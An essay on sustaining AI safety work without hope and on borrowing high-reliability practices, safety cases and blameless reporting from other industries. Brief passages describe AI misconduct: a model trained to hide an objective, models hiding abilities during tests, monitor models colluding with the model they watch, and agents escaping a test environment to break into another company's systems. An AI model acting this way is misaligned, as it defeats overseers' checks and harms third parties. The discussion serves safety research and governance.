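Norlock (2018), in *Perpetual Struggle*, combines Stoicism with pessimism in a way that suits safety work better. She was concerned about burnout among people who enter public policy and the helping professions. The political philosopher John Rawls had argued that great evils such as unjust war and persecution would eventually disappear under just institutions. Norlock thinks they will always recur, partly because each generation has to learn the lessons of history for itself and may not do so. People who set out to end them are therefore likely to be disappointed. She recommends that they aim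 to become good at resisting these evils, as housekeepers become good at a job that is never finished.

Norlock considers the objection that this only asks people to be happy like Sisyphus. She answers that "there is no hill". Someone who washes the dishes every day has not failed when the dishes get dirty again. She also concedes that she has arguably replaced one kind of hope with another, since her practitioners still hope to live and work well in a world they cannot perfect.

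Much safety work is upkeep, like housework. Inspectors check the same valves every year, and security teams patch one flaw after another. The comparison is weaker for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because a housekeeper can see that a plate is still dirty and wash it again.

Duty can also support work without hope. Kant held that an act can be a duty whatever its results, although he thought people need hope to keep doing it. An inspector who has promised the public an inspection owes them one even if she expects to find nothing. But a duty to protect people does not require acts that cannot protect them, just as a doctor has no duty to prescribe a useless drug. Working without hope therefore makes sense only if success is still possible, however unlikely. If the researcher became certain that her detector could never work, she might have a duty to do other safety work, but not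 to continue with that project.

### "Death with Dignity"

The best-known version of this view in AI safety comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). On 1 April 2022 he published a post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death With Dignity". The announcement was a joke, but most of the post was serious. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish says he had heard Yudkowsky say nearly all of it on other days.

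Yudkowsky argued that humanity was not going to solve AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. He put the chance of survival at about 0%, and noted that doubling it would still leave about 0%, which makes it hard to keep trying. He therefore suggested that people aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, a goal they could reach. *MIRI’s “Death with Dignity” in 60 seconds* defends this as a way around a weakness in human psychology. People who think nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, when they should do whatever has the best chance.

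He defined dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds in bits are

log₂(p / (1 − p)).

Each doubling of the odds adds one bit.

| Change in the chance of survival | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 1.01 |

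Three of these changes each raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, so they save the same number of lives on average, but one of them counts for far fewer bits. Bits therefore do not measure how much good an action does. They are meant to show progress when the probability barely moves.

Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1% and ten projects would each double the odds. The first raises the chance to only 0.2%. If all the others follow, the tenth raises it from about 34% to 51%, but it has such a large effect only because nine others came before it. Measuring progress in bits gives all ten equal credit, since each doubling of the odds is one bit.

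Yudkowsky also argued that dignity ruled out both accepting death, which would not improve the odds, and acting as if some unlikely scheme were bound to work because everyone would die otherwise. People who reason this way tend to do it repeatedly, and someone who relies on five assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true is planning for a situation with about a 1 in 3,000 chance of occurring. He opposed both lying to keep people calm and breaking ethical rules in desperation. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because something turned out easier than expected and people who had stayed realistic were ready to use it.

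### Whether log odds bring hope back

The log-odds measure works only if survival is possible, because doubling odds of zero leaves them at zero. Yudkowsky's "0%" must therefore be rounded. On the standard account of hope, anyone who wants humanity to survive and tries to improve the odds still has hope. He is asking people to give up their emotional investment in surviving, rather than hope in this sense.

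They could also justify the work without log odds. If the chance of success is 0.1%, doubling the odds adds 0.1 percentage points, which would save eight million of eight billion people on average. A researcher who raised the odds by only a thousandth of their value would still save 8,000 on average. Those expected lives give her a reason to work, and the log odds at most help her feel that she is making progress.

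The example of the ten projects has a related problem, because an honest estimate of survival already includes the work other people are likely to do. Someone who expected all ten projects to go ahead would put the chance at about 51% from the start. If she believes it is 0.1%, she must expect little help, so she cannot justify her project by assuming that nine more will follow.

Log odds can also favour the wrong project. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that the situation is grim, with a 1% chance that humanity survives, and a 10% chance that she is too pessimistic and the true figure is 50%. Project A would double the odds of survival only in the grim case, and project B only in the hopeful one. A gains more log odds on average (0.9 bits against 0.1), but B raises the overall chance of survival by more (about 1.7 percentage points against about 0.9).

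She should choose B, even though she thinks the hopeful case is unlikely. She puts the overall chance of survival at 5.9%, and 5 of those percentage points come from the possibility that things are less bad than she thinks. Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* describes a case like this, in which people avoid catastrophe by luck. Preparing for it does not break Yudkowsky's rule against comfortable assumptions, as long as she keeps its probability at her estimate of 10%.

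Someone trying to maximise average log odds might avoid free evidence. Suppose the chance of survival seems to be 0.55%, and a study would show that it is either 0.1% or 1%, with each result equally likely. Reading the study leaves the average chance at 0.55% but lowers the average log odds by 0.8 bits. In reply to a similar objection, Yudkowsky said that people should aim in the long run to raise the probability of survival, and pursue gains in log odds as a short-term target while that probability is very low. This answers the objection, but it also means that people should not use log odds to choose between projects when the two aims conflict.

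### Hope, mood and effort

Ladish agrees with Yudkowsky's strategy but finds his phrase for it, "dying with dignity," depressing because it usually refers to terminally ill people who have stopped fighting. He prefers "playing to your outs," an expression from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind will usually lose if she plays safely, so she works out which cards could still win her the game and plays as if she will draw one. She knows she will probably lose, but she keeps looking for a way to win until the game is over.

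A card player knows what is in her deck, but nobody has a list of the ways to survive advanced AI. Ladish partly acknowledges this weakness in the comparison and replies that people who cannot see an out should spend their time looking for one. He also distinguishes betting on a convenient assumption from working on something that every good outcome requires. If survival requires both a reliable detector and an agreement between governments, a researcher can reasonably build the detector while doubting that the agreement will come. However, desperate play is a mistake if the position is less desperate than it looks. In the example of projects A and B, someone who considered only the grim case would choose the worse project.

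*Fighting without hope*, a 2023 post by Akash, separates beliefs from feelings. Epistemic hope is thinking that a plan is likely to work, and emotional hope is feeling good about it. In the post's examples, Alice, Bob and Carol all work hard. Alice thinks her plan has an 80% chance of working and feels good. Bob gives his less than 10%, but he is proud of his colleagues for taking on a hard problem. Carol also gives hers less than 10%, and she feels frustrated and hopeless.

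Bob resembles the hopeful patients and lottery players that philosophers discuss, so Carol is the real test of whether people can work without hope. *Despair* (2025) treats passivity as a key feature of despair, and by that account Carol has not fallen into it, because she keeps working. Akash suggests that she may keep going out of habit, because she has something to protect, because she sees herself as a person who tries, or to impress her friends. Some of these motives would keep her working even if the work were useless. The post ends with a question to readers about how people find motivation without hope, so it shows that Carol's position is coherent but not how many people could stay in it for long.

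Nate Soares, also of MIRI, offers more practical advice in his essay series *Replacing Guilt*. As Akash describes in *A summary of every Replacing Guilt post*, Soares reminds people who feel like giving up that doing nothing is also a choice with consequences. He advises them to let their mood depend on the task in front of them rather than on the state of the world, so that they can be grim when there is hard work to do and relax afterwards. He also advises them to commit fully to the best available plan, however poor its odds, until they find a better one.

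Soares illustrates this last point with would-be entrepreneurs he met while running a student club. Some were wildly optimistic and failed for obvious reasons. Others were competent and realistic, but knowing the odds kept them from committing to their ideas. He thinks people can learn to combine the first group's enthusiasm with the second group's judgement. This is only an anecdote, and some of the realistic students may have been right to hold back.

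None of these writers claims to have found an attitude that suits everyone. Ladish says that people who find Yudkowsky's version helpful should use it. *A Way To Be Okay*, a post about coping with dread that draws on conversations with Soares, presents its method as one option among several. Letting people choose seems right for private motivation, where an attitude only has to keep someone working well without distorting her judgement.

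### What public despair does to other people

A researcher who announces that success is hopeless may affect people who respond to hopelessness differently than she does. One reader of Yudkowsky's post wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, while a computer science student wrote that it had persuaded two out of three friends not to work on AI safety. These comments show that both effects occur, but not which is more common.

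Despair can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose each of the ten projects that would double the odds has a different leader, and each leader will go ahead only if she expects the others to do so. If they all believe the chance of survival is 0.1%, none of them goes ahead and it stays at 0.1%, but if they all believe it is 51%, they do the work and it becomes 51%. This cannot happen if the projects would fail anyway, so someone who despairs because she thinks no available project would help is not necessarily causing the failure she predicts.

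Yudkowsky had considered the danger of discouraging people. He wrote that he had tried for some time to avoid causing panic, but that this had not particularly worked. He argued that if people who care about safety lie about the odds, others cannot trust them when a real opportunity appears, and they cannot easily coordinate even among themselves.

His argument is a good reason not to exaggerate the chance of success, but honesty does not require presenting a forecast as if nothing could change the outcome. A researcher can give the other leaders the information they need by saying what she expects if nobody does more, and what she expects if ten more projects go ahead. She should also avoid rounding 0.1% down to zero in public. Colleagues may understand the shorthand, but an official who hears "0%" may reasonably conclude that there is nothing to fund.

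### When nobody can tell good work from bad

People who stop hoping for results need another standard for their work. Norlock proposes skilled practice, and Yudkowsky proposes adding bits, each of which doubles humanity's odds of survival. Soares disagrees with any standard that rewards effort for its own sake, and writes that "we will be measured only by what actually happens". By that test, a researcher who doubled those odds shortly before humanity died out would have achieved nothing that lasted.

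Soares is right that safety work is for the people it protects, but his standard does not help anyone judge a year's work if the result will not be known for decades. Norlock's standard is easier to apply where practitioners get quick feedback, which safety researchers seldom get. They also disagree about which work makes a disaster less likely.

Log odds do not solve this problem, because nobody can measure how many bits a project adds. Suppose every project either adds or removes 0.01 bits, and a researcher picks a helpful one 60% of the time. Her projects then add an average of 0.002 bits each. If she picks a helpful one only half the time, the average is zero, however hard she works. She could still feel that she was adding dignity, and she would get no feedback showing that she wasn't.

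She can at least judge the parts of her work that other people can check, if she chooses her tests in advance and lets outsiders try to break the detector. These habits make her more likely to notice useless work, but they cannot prove that careful work is useful, because a field can run careful experiments that have no bearing on the real danger. Doing the work well can replace success as a daily goal, but someone still has to ask from time to time whether the work could lead to success at all.

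MIRI asked that question about its own research. In 2024, it said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on, and called candid communication a good default. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gives the new objective as persuading major powers to halt frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI had lost confidence in technical research as the way to prevent disaster, but it kept that aim and looked for another way to achieve it, much as Ladish had advised.

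## Relying on organisations instead of personal resolve

Hope, grit, endorsement and a sense of dignity all have to come from the person doing the work. Engineers in hazardous industries usually try to rely on these less, by arranging the work so that important checks happen even when nobody believes in them. An inspector who has lost hope still measures the pipe on Tuesday because it is on her schedule, and a colleague who measures it again will notice if she made up the figure.

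On this view, an organisation can have commitments that do not depend on anyone's mood. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply research on past disasters to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They point out that letting people raise a concern does not prevent anything by itself, and that the organisation must also have agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time.

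### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

In the mid-1980s Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that ran hazardous operations with very few serious accidents. They later called these high-reliability organisations. Their main examples were the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility with a large power grid and a nuclear plant. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use because nobody yet knew enough about these places to ask the right questions, so the team relied on close observation.

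*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports observations from aircraft carriers, where jets took off and landed on a short, moving deck, close to fuel and live bombs. Many of the crew were about twenty years old, and almost the whole crew was replaced about every forty months, so the safety record could not depend on a few exceptional people.

Safe landings on aircraft carriers depended partly on cross-checking. A jet lands by hooking a cable, and before each landing the crew must set the four separate engines that brake the cables for the aircraft's weight and speed. A different team set each engine by hand, two other stations repeated the settings, and as many as a dozen people listened in. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings. No recorded setting error had cost it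 an aircraft. By the 3/n rule, the chance of such an error was probably below 3 in a million per setting.

The researchers had expected constant turnover to make the ships less safe. They concluded that it also protected crews from complacency, because nearly everyone aboard was always teaching or learning a job. Newcomers questioned the usual procedures and long-serving petty officers defended them, so crews regularly scrutinised even routine details.

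### Five principles and a "dynamic non-event"

The psychologist Karl Weick soon joined the Berkeley group. He and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed its findings into five principles:

- Preoccupation with failure: staff treat small errors and near misses as signs that something larger may be wrong.
- Reluctance to simplify: they distrust the first neat explanation of an anomaly.
- Sensitivity to operations: managers keep track of what is happening on the front line, which may differ from the plan.
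- Commitment to resilience: everyone prepares to contain and recover from the errors that prevention misses.
- Deference to expertise: in an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever her rank.

Weick also described reliability as a "dynamic non-event". It is a non-event because nobody notices an accident that does not happen, and it is dynamic because people have to keep making small corrections to prevent one. Someone who sees only the absence of accidents may conclude that the corrections are unnecessary. In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), Weick recommended that organisations praise reliability.

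James Reason, a psychologist who studied human error, thought the right attitude to a good safety record was "chronic unease", a constant suspicion that something is about to go wrong. On the carriers, this was largely a matter of assigned tasks. Experienced crew members monitored the radio channels for anything out of the ordinary, which they could do whether or not they felt uneasy that day.

### Reporting errors without blame

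In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so reports do not go straight to the regulator that could punish the people who file them. If a pilot drifts from her assigned altitude, she can describe what happened. Analysts then remove her name and compare her report with others to find hazards that no single crew could see. An engineer who is too demoralised to campaign for a repair can probably still fill in a report form.

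Near misses also provide evidence much faster than accidents do. Suppose the regulator from the first section again has a credence of 0.5 in a measure that would cut the yearly risk of an accident from 5% to 1%. If near misses are 100 times as common as accidents and the measure reduces both by the same proportion, she should expect about five near misses a year if it is useless and one if it works. If near misses are random and independent (a Poisson distribution), a year with exactly one is about 11 times as likely if the measure works as if it is useless, so one such year raises her credence to 0.92. Without near-miss reports, she needed 54 years without an accident to reach 0.9.

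The calculation assumes that near misses have the same causes as accidents and that people report all of them. If staff fear punishment and report only one in five, a useless measure would produce the same figures as a successful one. Protecting them therefore makes the data more reliable as well as more plentiful.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar system for AI companies, with anonymous reports and no penalties. Some companies have promised parts of such a system. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 developers' written policies, gave Anthropic 90% for its reporting arrangements, which include anonymity and protection from retaliation. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less on risk culture more broadly. The scores measure only what the companies wrote down, so their practices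 may be better or worse than the scores suggest.

### Independent safety staff

A report achieves little if it reaches only people who would rather not act on it. According to Kroll and colleagues, the risk department of Silicon Valley Bank ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bond holdings. The risk staff could not make the bank change course, and it responded by changing assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss as rates rose, and the sales set off the bank run that destroyed it.

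Barkett and colleagues find the same weakness in aviation and spaceflight. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, whose managers overruled objections from their own engineers. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. At NASA, safety engineers answered to managers who were under pressure to launch. Barkett and colleagues recommend that safety staff at AI companies report through a separate chain of command and have the power to delay or halt a release without being overridden by the managers who want to ship it.

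A separate budget also protects a safety team's independence, because a product manager who pays for the team can shrink it after an unwelcome finding. Independence helps most when the staff's own motivation is weak, since they need much less courage to contradict a stranger in another department than the person who decides their salary.

Companies cannot get the same benefit by simply telling someone to disagree. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had little effect on a group when the dissent was insincere or the others saw it as a formality. This is a reason to give the job to someone with real doubts, like the researcher with the 5% detector, instead of rotating it among people who all want to launch.

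### The right to stop

On the carriers, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck was obliged to suspend operations at once, without asking permission, if he saw a serious danger. His superiors might review his judgement later, but Rochlin and colleagues report that nobody would penalise him for being wrong, and that he would often be publicly congratulated if he was right.

Protecting people who raise false alarms makes sense because most justified alarms will be false. If halting a landing costs $10,000 and a crash costs $50 million, a sailor should halt the landing whenever the chance of a crash exceeds 1 in 5,000. At that threshold, he will raise thousands of false alarms for each crash he prevents. If he expected a reprimand for each one, he would wait until he was nearly certain, which would usually be too late to prevent the crash.

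People with a formal right to object may still not use it. In 2001 the American submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing training ship and sank it, killing nine people. APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, notes that a sonar operator and a technician had not questioned their captain, although their job descriptions required them to.

Large internet companies have tried to make some decisions to stop automatic. Their reliability engineers set an "error budget", which is the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its budget, the company delays launches of new features. Kroll and colleagues add that senior managers can often overrule this, but the process is deliberately burdensome and includes a written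 review afterwards. The engineers do not have to persuade anyone to stop in the middle of a launch, because the managers accepted the limit earlier, when they were calmer.

Downtime happens often and is easy to count, so a company can set this limit sensibly. An AI developer has no comparable budget for catastrophes. It could still set limits on warning signs, such as the number of times a model gets past its access controls in a month, provided someone has the authority to enforce those limits.

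### Drills

Drills prepare people to act without having to work out what to do or find the will to do it. They also give prevention workers visible results, which they otherwise lack. A crew that could not contain a practice fire in March but can in June knows it has improved, even if there has never been a real fire.

Cutting drills can damage both safety and morale. Rochlin and colleagues followed one aircraft carrier whose preparation for deployment was cut by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. The risks were visibly higher, and officers and sailors were openly unhappy with their own performance.

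Some exercises take place on paper. In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and lists the likely reasons, which lets members voice doubts without seeming disloyal. Others use real systems. Engineers at internet companies, for example, deliberately break parts of a running service to practise restoring it. Such tests also need care. The Chernobyl disaster happened during a safety test that the plant had delayed until late at night to keep supplying nearby factories with power.

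AI developers have begun to hold comparable exercises. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, describes one that Marks and colleagues ran. One team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and avoid revealing it, and other teams had to discover what was wrong. Several succeeded, but the team without access to the training data failed. An outside auditor without that access might fail too, and it is useful to learn that before a real case.

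### Perrow's and Sagan's objections

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a system with two particular properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, whatever practices its staff follow and however careful they are. The first property is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one failure leads quickly to the next, with little time to step in.

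Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken picture of the reactor. Perrow also thought that complexity and tight coupling make opposite demands on management, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgement, while tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions at once.

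The Berkeley researchers' answer to the second point was that the organisations they studied switched between the two styles. Roberts reports that decisions followed the hierarchy in routine operations but passed to the people with the most relevant knowledge in emergencies. Organisations can also loosen the coupling, as air traffic controllers do by keeping aircraft about five miles apart so that there is time to correct a mistake.

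The political scientist Scott Sagan then compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. In formerly classified archives, he found a series of close calls unknown to the public. The abstract of his talk *Limits of safety* gives three reasons the organisations in charge were less safe than they seemed: extra safety devices often introduced hidden ways for several devices to fail together, tight coupling spread failures quickly, and members' loyalty to their own units limited what anyone learned from accidents.

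A shared cause of failure can cancel most of the benefit of a backup. Suppose each of two alarms fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both alarms fail together once in a million uses. If 5% of each alarm's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together about once in 20,000 uses, or 50 times as often.

A safety device can also create a new danger. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order to take off, and pilots were preparing to launch nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer stopped them.

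Optimists can reply that somebody did stop them, and that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. Sagan attributed more of this record to luck. The evidence does not settle the matter, partly because each side can explain almost any outcome. Perrow argued that an accident will happen eventually, and no period without accidents can disprove that. A defender of high-reliability theory can say after any accident that the organisation had stopped being highly reliable. APSF says this about the *Greeneville*, arguing that the submarine's culture collapsed within hours.

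Sagan's findings are useful even if neither theory is wholly right. They suggest checking whether two safeguards share a weakness before treating them as independent. For example, an AI company that uses one model to monitor another should ask whether the same training has given both the same blind spot.

### Successful organisations and new technologies

Most research on high reliability starts by choosing organisations that already seem reliable, a weakness Roberts acknowledges. Finding that eight out of ten safe organisations cross-check their work would mean little unless we also knew how many unsafe ones do.

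Observers also cannot easily tell which habits matter. Roberts retells a story, probably invented, about an American artillery crew just before the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the man in that position used to hold the horses. Roberts suspects that high-reliability organisations have similar leftover habits, which the researchers missed because they knew little of the organisations' history.

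Attempts to spread these practices could test them better, but the results so far are not encouraging. *Safety III*, a paper on accident prevention in healthcare, finds that hospitals have made relatively little progress in reducing preventable harm since 1999, outside a few areas, despite concerted efforts. Those efforts also included other methods, so the lack of progress is only weak evidence against high-reliability practices. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the conclusions of this research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

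The bigger problem for unprecedented dangers is that many of the rules that made these organisations reliable came from earlier errors. Roberts lists a reluctance to learn their main tasks by trial and error as one of their defining features, since they might not survive the first error. Yet Rochlin and colleagues call the carriers' manuals a record of historical mistakes. They also predicted that the Soviet navy, which was fitting out its first large carrier, would need several training cycles of two or three years each to approach Western standards, and would lose lives on the way unless it was remarkably lucky.

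A typical carrier deployment included 8,000 to 10,000 landings, while an AI company may release a few major models a year. If the company has released ten without a catastrophe, and the risk was the same each time, the 95% upper confidence bound on that risk is still about 26% per release.

AI companies learn quickly about smaller failures because people use their models many millions of times a day. They have also had serious accidents that they could survive and study. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another company's live systems. Investigators can use such incidents to improve containment, as they use air crashes to improve aircraft.

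Kroll and colleagues conclude that AI is not exceptional and that established safety methods apply to it, based on the success of reliability engineering at internet companies. Their argument is persuasive for failures that recur, but they deliberately set aside hypothetical catastrophes from future AI systems, so their evidence does not show that the same methods would prevent one. Barkett and colleagues concede that the comparison with older industries is imperfect, because an engineer can inspect a worn seal, while it is often unclear whether an odd response from an AI model is a warning sign.

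Some of the principles can still guide research before there has been an accident to learn from. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) turns them into requirements for individual studies, such as specific documentation, attempts by others to break the result, and several layers of checks. The researcher could meet all of these requirements with her detector, but she would still not have the record of a quarter of a million landings.

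### Safety cases and the burden of proof

When an organisation cannot learn by repetition, it has to argue that a system is safe before using it, and a safety case sets out that argument. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and other industries later adopted them.

Developers begin by claiming, for example, that an AI system will not lead to a catastrophe. They then list the events that could make the claim false. An example by Feakins and colleagues has two: the system helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction, or it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each event, the developers explain which controls they applied during design, at release and afterwards, and support each explanation with evidence. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk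 or pay for further precautions.

A safety case can also hold back a release when the evidence is inconclusive, because the developers must prove that the system is safe. Clean tests cannot rule out a rare failure, so developers and objectors may both be unable to prove their point. If the objectors had to prove that the system was dangerous, a tired safety team that stopped arguing would in effect have approved the release.

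Barkett and colleagues describe how NASA lost this protection before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Managers were under pressure from a slipping schedule, and earlier flights had survived damage to the booster rockets' seals, so they came to expect proof that a launch was unsafe. The night before the disaster, engineers warned that cold weather could make the seals fail, but they could not meet that standard. Barkett and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies require positive evidence of safety before each stage of a release.

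A reviewer who has lost interest can still approve a bad safety case. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a document that only confirms a decision already made. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that outside auditors examine companies' internal safety cases as well as their test results, and check whether staff look for hidden weaknesses before they cause an incident.

Feakins and colleagues think that safety cases for AI begin too late. Developers mostly write them when a model is finished, and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices its designers made from the start, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. British regulators require companies to reduce risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. Feakins and colleagues suggest that this rule can help even where the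 possible harm is human extinction. But almost no precaution looks too expensive beside a harm that large, so the rule gives a company little idea of when it has done enough.

In Google DeepMind's paper, Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case that developers can now make in some detail, and they acknowledge the limits of both. An inability case is an argument that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. They thought this kind suited the models of 2025 but might soon stop working, and a model could defeat it by hiding its abilities during tests. A control case is an argument that monitoring and restrictions would stop a model that did try. To test this, people take charge of the model and try to get something harmful past the safeguards. The case can fail if the monitors are AI models that cooperate with the one they are watching, so developers may use weaker models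 that they have more reason to trust.

Shah and colleagues expect neither kind to be enough for highly capable systems, and the alternatives they list all need much more research. One is to understand a model's internal processes well enough to spot the activity that precedes deception, which is the purpose of the researcher's detector. Even a project that will probably fail may therefore be worth funding if it could supply an argument that nobody can yet make.

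They also admit that a safety case can undervalue useful work. Their example is training a model to pursue only short-term goals, so that it has no incentive to set up later rewards in ways its overseers would not notice. This training helps most when nobody would see a problem, so it is hard to gather evidence that it helped. A company that paid only for work that strengthened its safety cases would probably drop it. To continue such work, the company would need to set money aside for it, and someone would have to defend that budget every year with little evidence.

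## When to stop: the case for quitting, halting or changing course

A team that defends its budget every year with little evidence may be protecting useful work or a mistake. Its members are poorly positioned to judge which it is, because they chose the project and earn their living from it. Hope, grit and endorsement can keep them going either way. People often persist with failing projects for bad reasons, and useless safety work can leave the public in more danger than no work at all.

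### Paying more for one's own mistake

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, the psychologist Barry Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to act as a company's financial vice-president. Half of them chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development. Staw then showed them five years of invented results, in which the division they chose had done well or badly, and asked them to split another $20 million between the two. The other students made only the second decision and were told that someone else had made the first.

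| Who chose the division | Average second grant if it had done well | Average second grant if it had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $9.18 million | $13.07 million |
| Someone else | $8.35 million | $9.43 million |

Students gave the most money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. Staw thought they were trying to prove that their first decision had been right. The evidence of bias is that they gave about $3.6 million more than students who saw the same bad results but had not chosen the division. The experiment does not show that the $13.07 million they gave was too much, since a struggling division may need money more than a successful one.

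Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) offered a less embarrassing explanation for escalation. Students who picked a division presumably thought it had better prospects, while some who inherited the choice would have picked the other. In their own experiments, participants' preferences could account for the effect of responsibility. If that is right, people who escalate may just be slow to give up an opinion, and defenders of grit recommend something close to that.

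Joel Brockner's 1992 review concluded that self-justification only partly explains why people persist with failing projects. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of many studies and found that people do tend to persist more when they are responsible for the original decision and when they have already spent more. Most of this evidence comes from short exercises with imaginary money. Safety researchers have years of their own work at stake, and their bad results are usually more ambiguous than a company division's accounts, so they can more easily explain failure away.

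### Safety work that could not have found a problem

A useless safety project wastes money, like any useless research project, but it can also create false assurance that leads people to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody knew how to manage, and called them "fantasy documents". Oil companies had plans for cleaning up a huge spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound, but when the *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil there in 1989, crews recovered only a small part of it. Clarke found that planners often make an unmanageable disaster look manageable by comparing it with something familiar. American officials, for example, planned for nuclear war as if it were a large natural disaster. The planners need not be lying. Their documents reassure the public and regulators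 that someone is in control, and may reassure the planners too.

Rae and Alexander (2017) describe a related problem in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*. Some safety activities raise people's confidence far more than they add to anyone's knowledge of the danger. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a system is dangerous, and an inspection would pass 99% of safe systems and 95% of dangerous ones. After a pass, her estimate should fall only to about 19%. If she wrongly believes that the inspection passes 10% of dangerous systems, her estimate will fall to about 2.5%, and she may approve a system she would otherwise have rejected.

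Engineers finished a safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft a year before one caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people involved in the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a form to complete and missed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

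In *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019), Rae and Provan explain why organisations keep up activities like this. They distinguish what people do in the name of safety from how safe the operation is. Managers hold safety meetings, prepare evidence for regulators and write procedures, and they also make physical changes, such as fitting a guard to a machine. The physical changes affect the danger directly, while the rest must work through someone's later decisions. But meetings and documents also satisfy outsiders and show that the organisation cares, so it has reasons to continue them whether or not they prevent accidents. Their survival is therefore not evidence that they work, although they may.

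Before an activity begins, an organisation can ask which results would change its plans. An AI company might run 520 red-team prompts before every release, although so few prompts can reveal little about a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. If no result would delay the release, or the tests could not produce one that would, the tests serve only to reassure the company.

Work that makes a system safer can also increase the total danger. Suppose a company will release a model only if it estimates the risk of disaster at below 2%. Without safety research the risk is 10%, so the company keeps the model switched off and nobody is in danger. Research cuts the risk to 1%, and the company releases the model. The public's risk has risen from zero to 1%, even though the researchers did their jobs well. The usual reply is that a rival would have released something worse. If the company's release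 would keep a rival's 10%-risk model off the market, it lowers the overall risk whenever the rival's chance of releasing that model would otherwise be above 10%. In a race between AI companies, though, both models may well be released.

### Whether alignment is the right goal

These examples concern particular activities, but Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, questions the aim of a whole field. He makes three claims and thinks success on one would not settle the next.

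The first is that alignment has no clear target. People's values conflict and change, and AI systems may themselves change them. Investigators also can't judge a system by its consequences alone. If an AI system had in 2000 invented the design behind today's language models, its developers might reasonably have considered it aligned, and nobody should reverse that judgment just because the design later caused harm. Großmann therefore wants developers to set the target in advance. Otherwise they can describe any bad outcome as unintended, and no evidence could test the claim that a system is aligned.

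His second claim is that developers cannot guarantee alignment in open-ended use, even with a clear target. He bases this partly on the formal limits described at the start and partly on practical difficulties. Training rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, and the model may learn to satisfy only the stand-in. Helpful and harmful knowledge can also overlap. Großmann imagines a model that notices a previously unknown flaw in a popular code library while writing a secure chat program. It avoids the flaw with an odd workaround, which shows attackers where to look.

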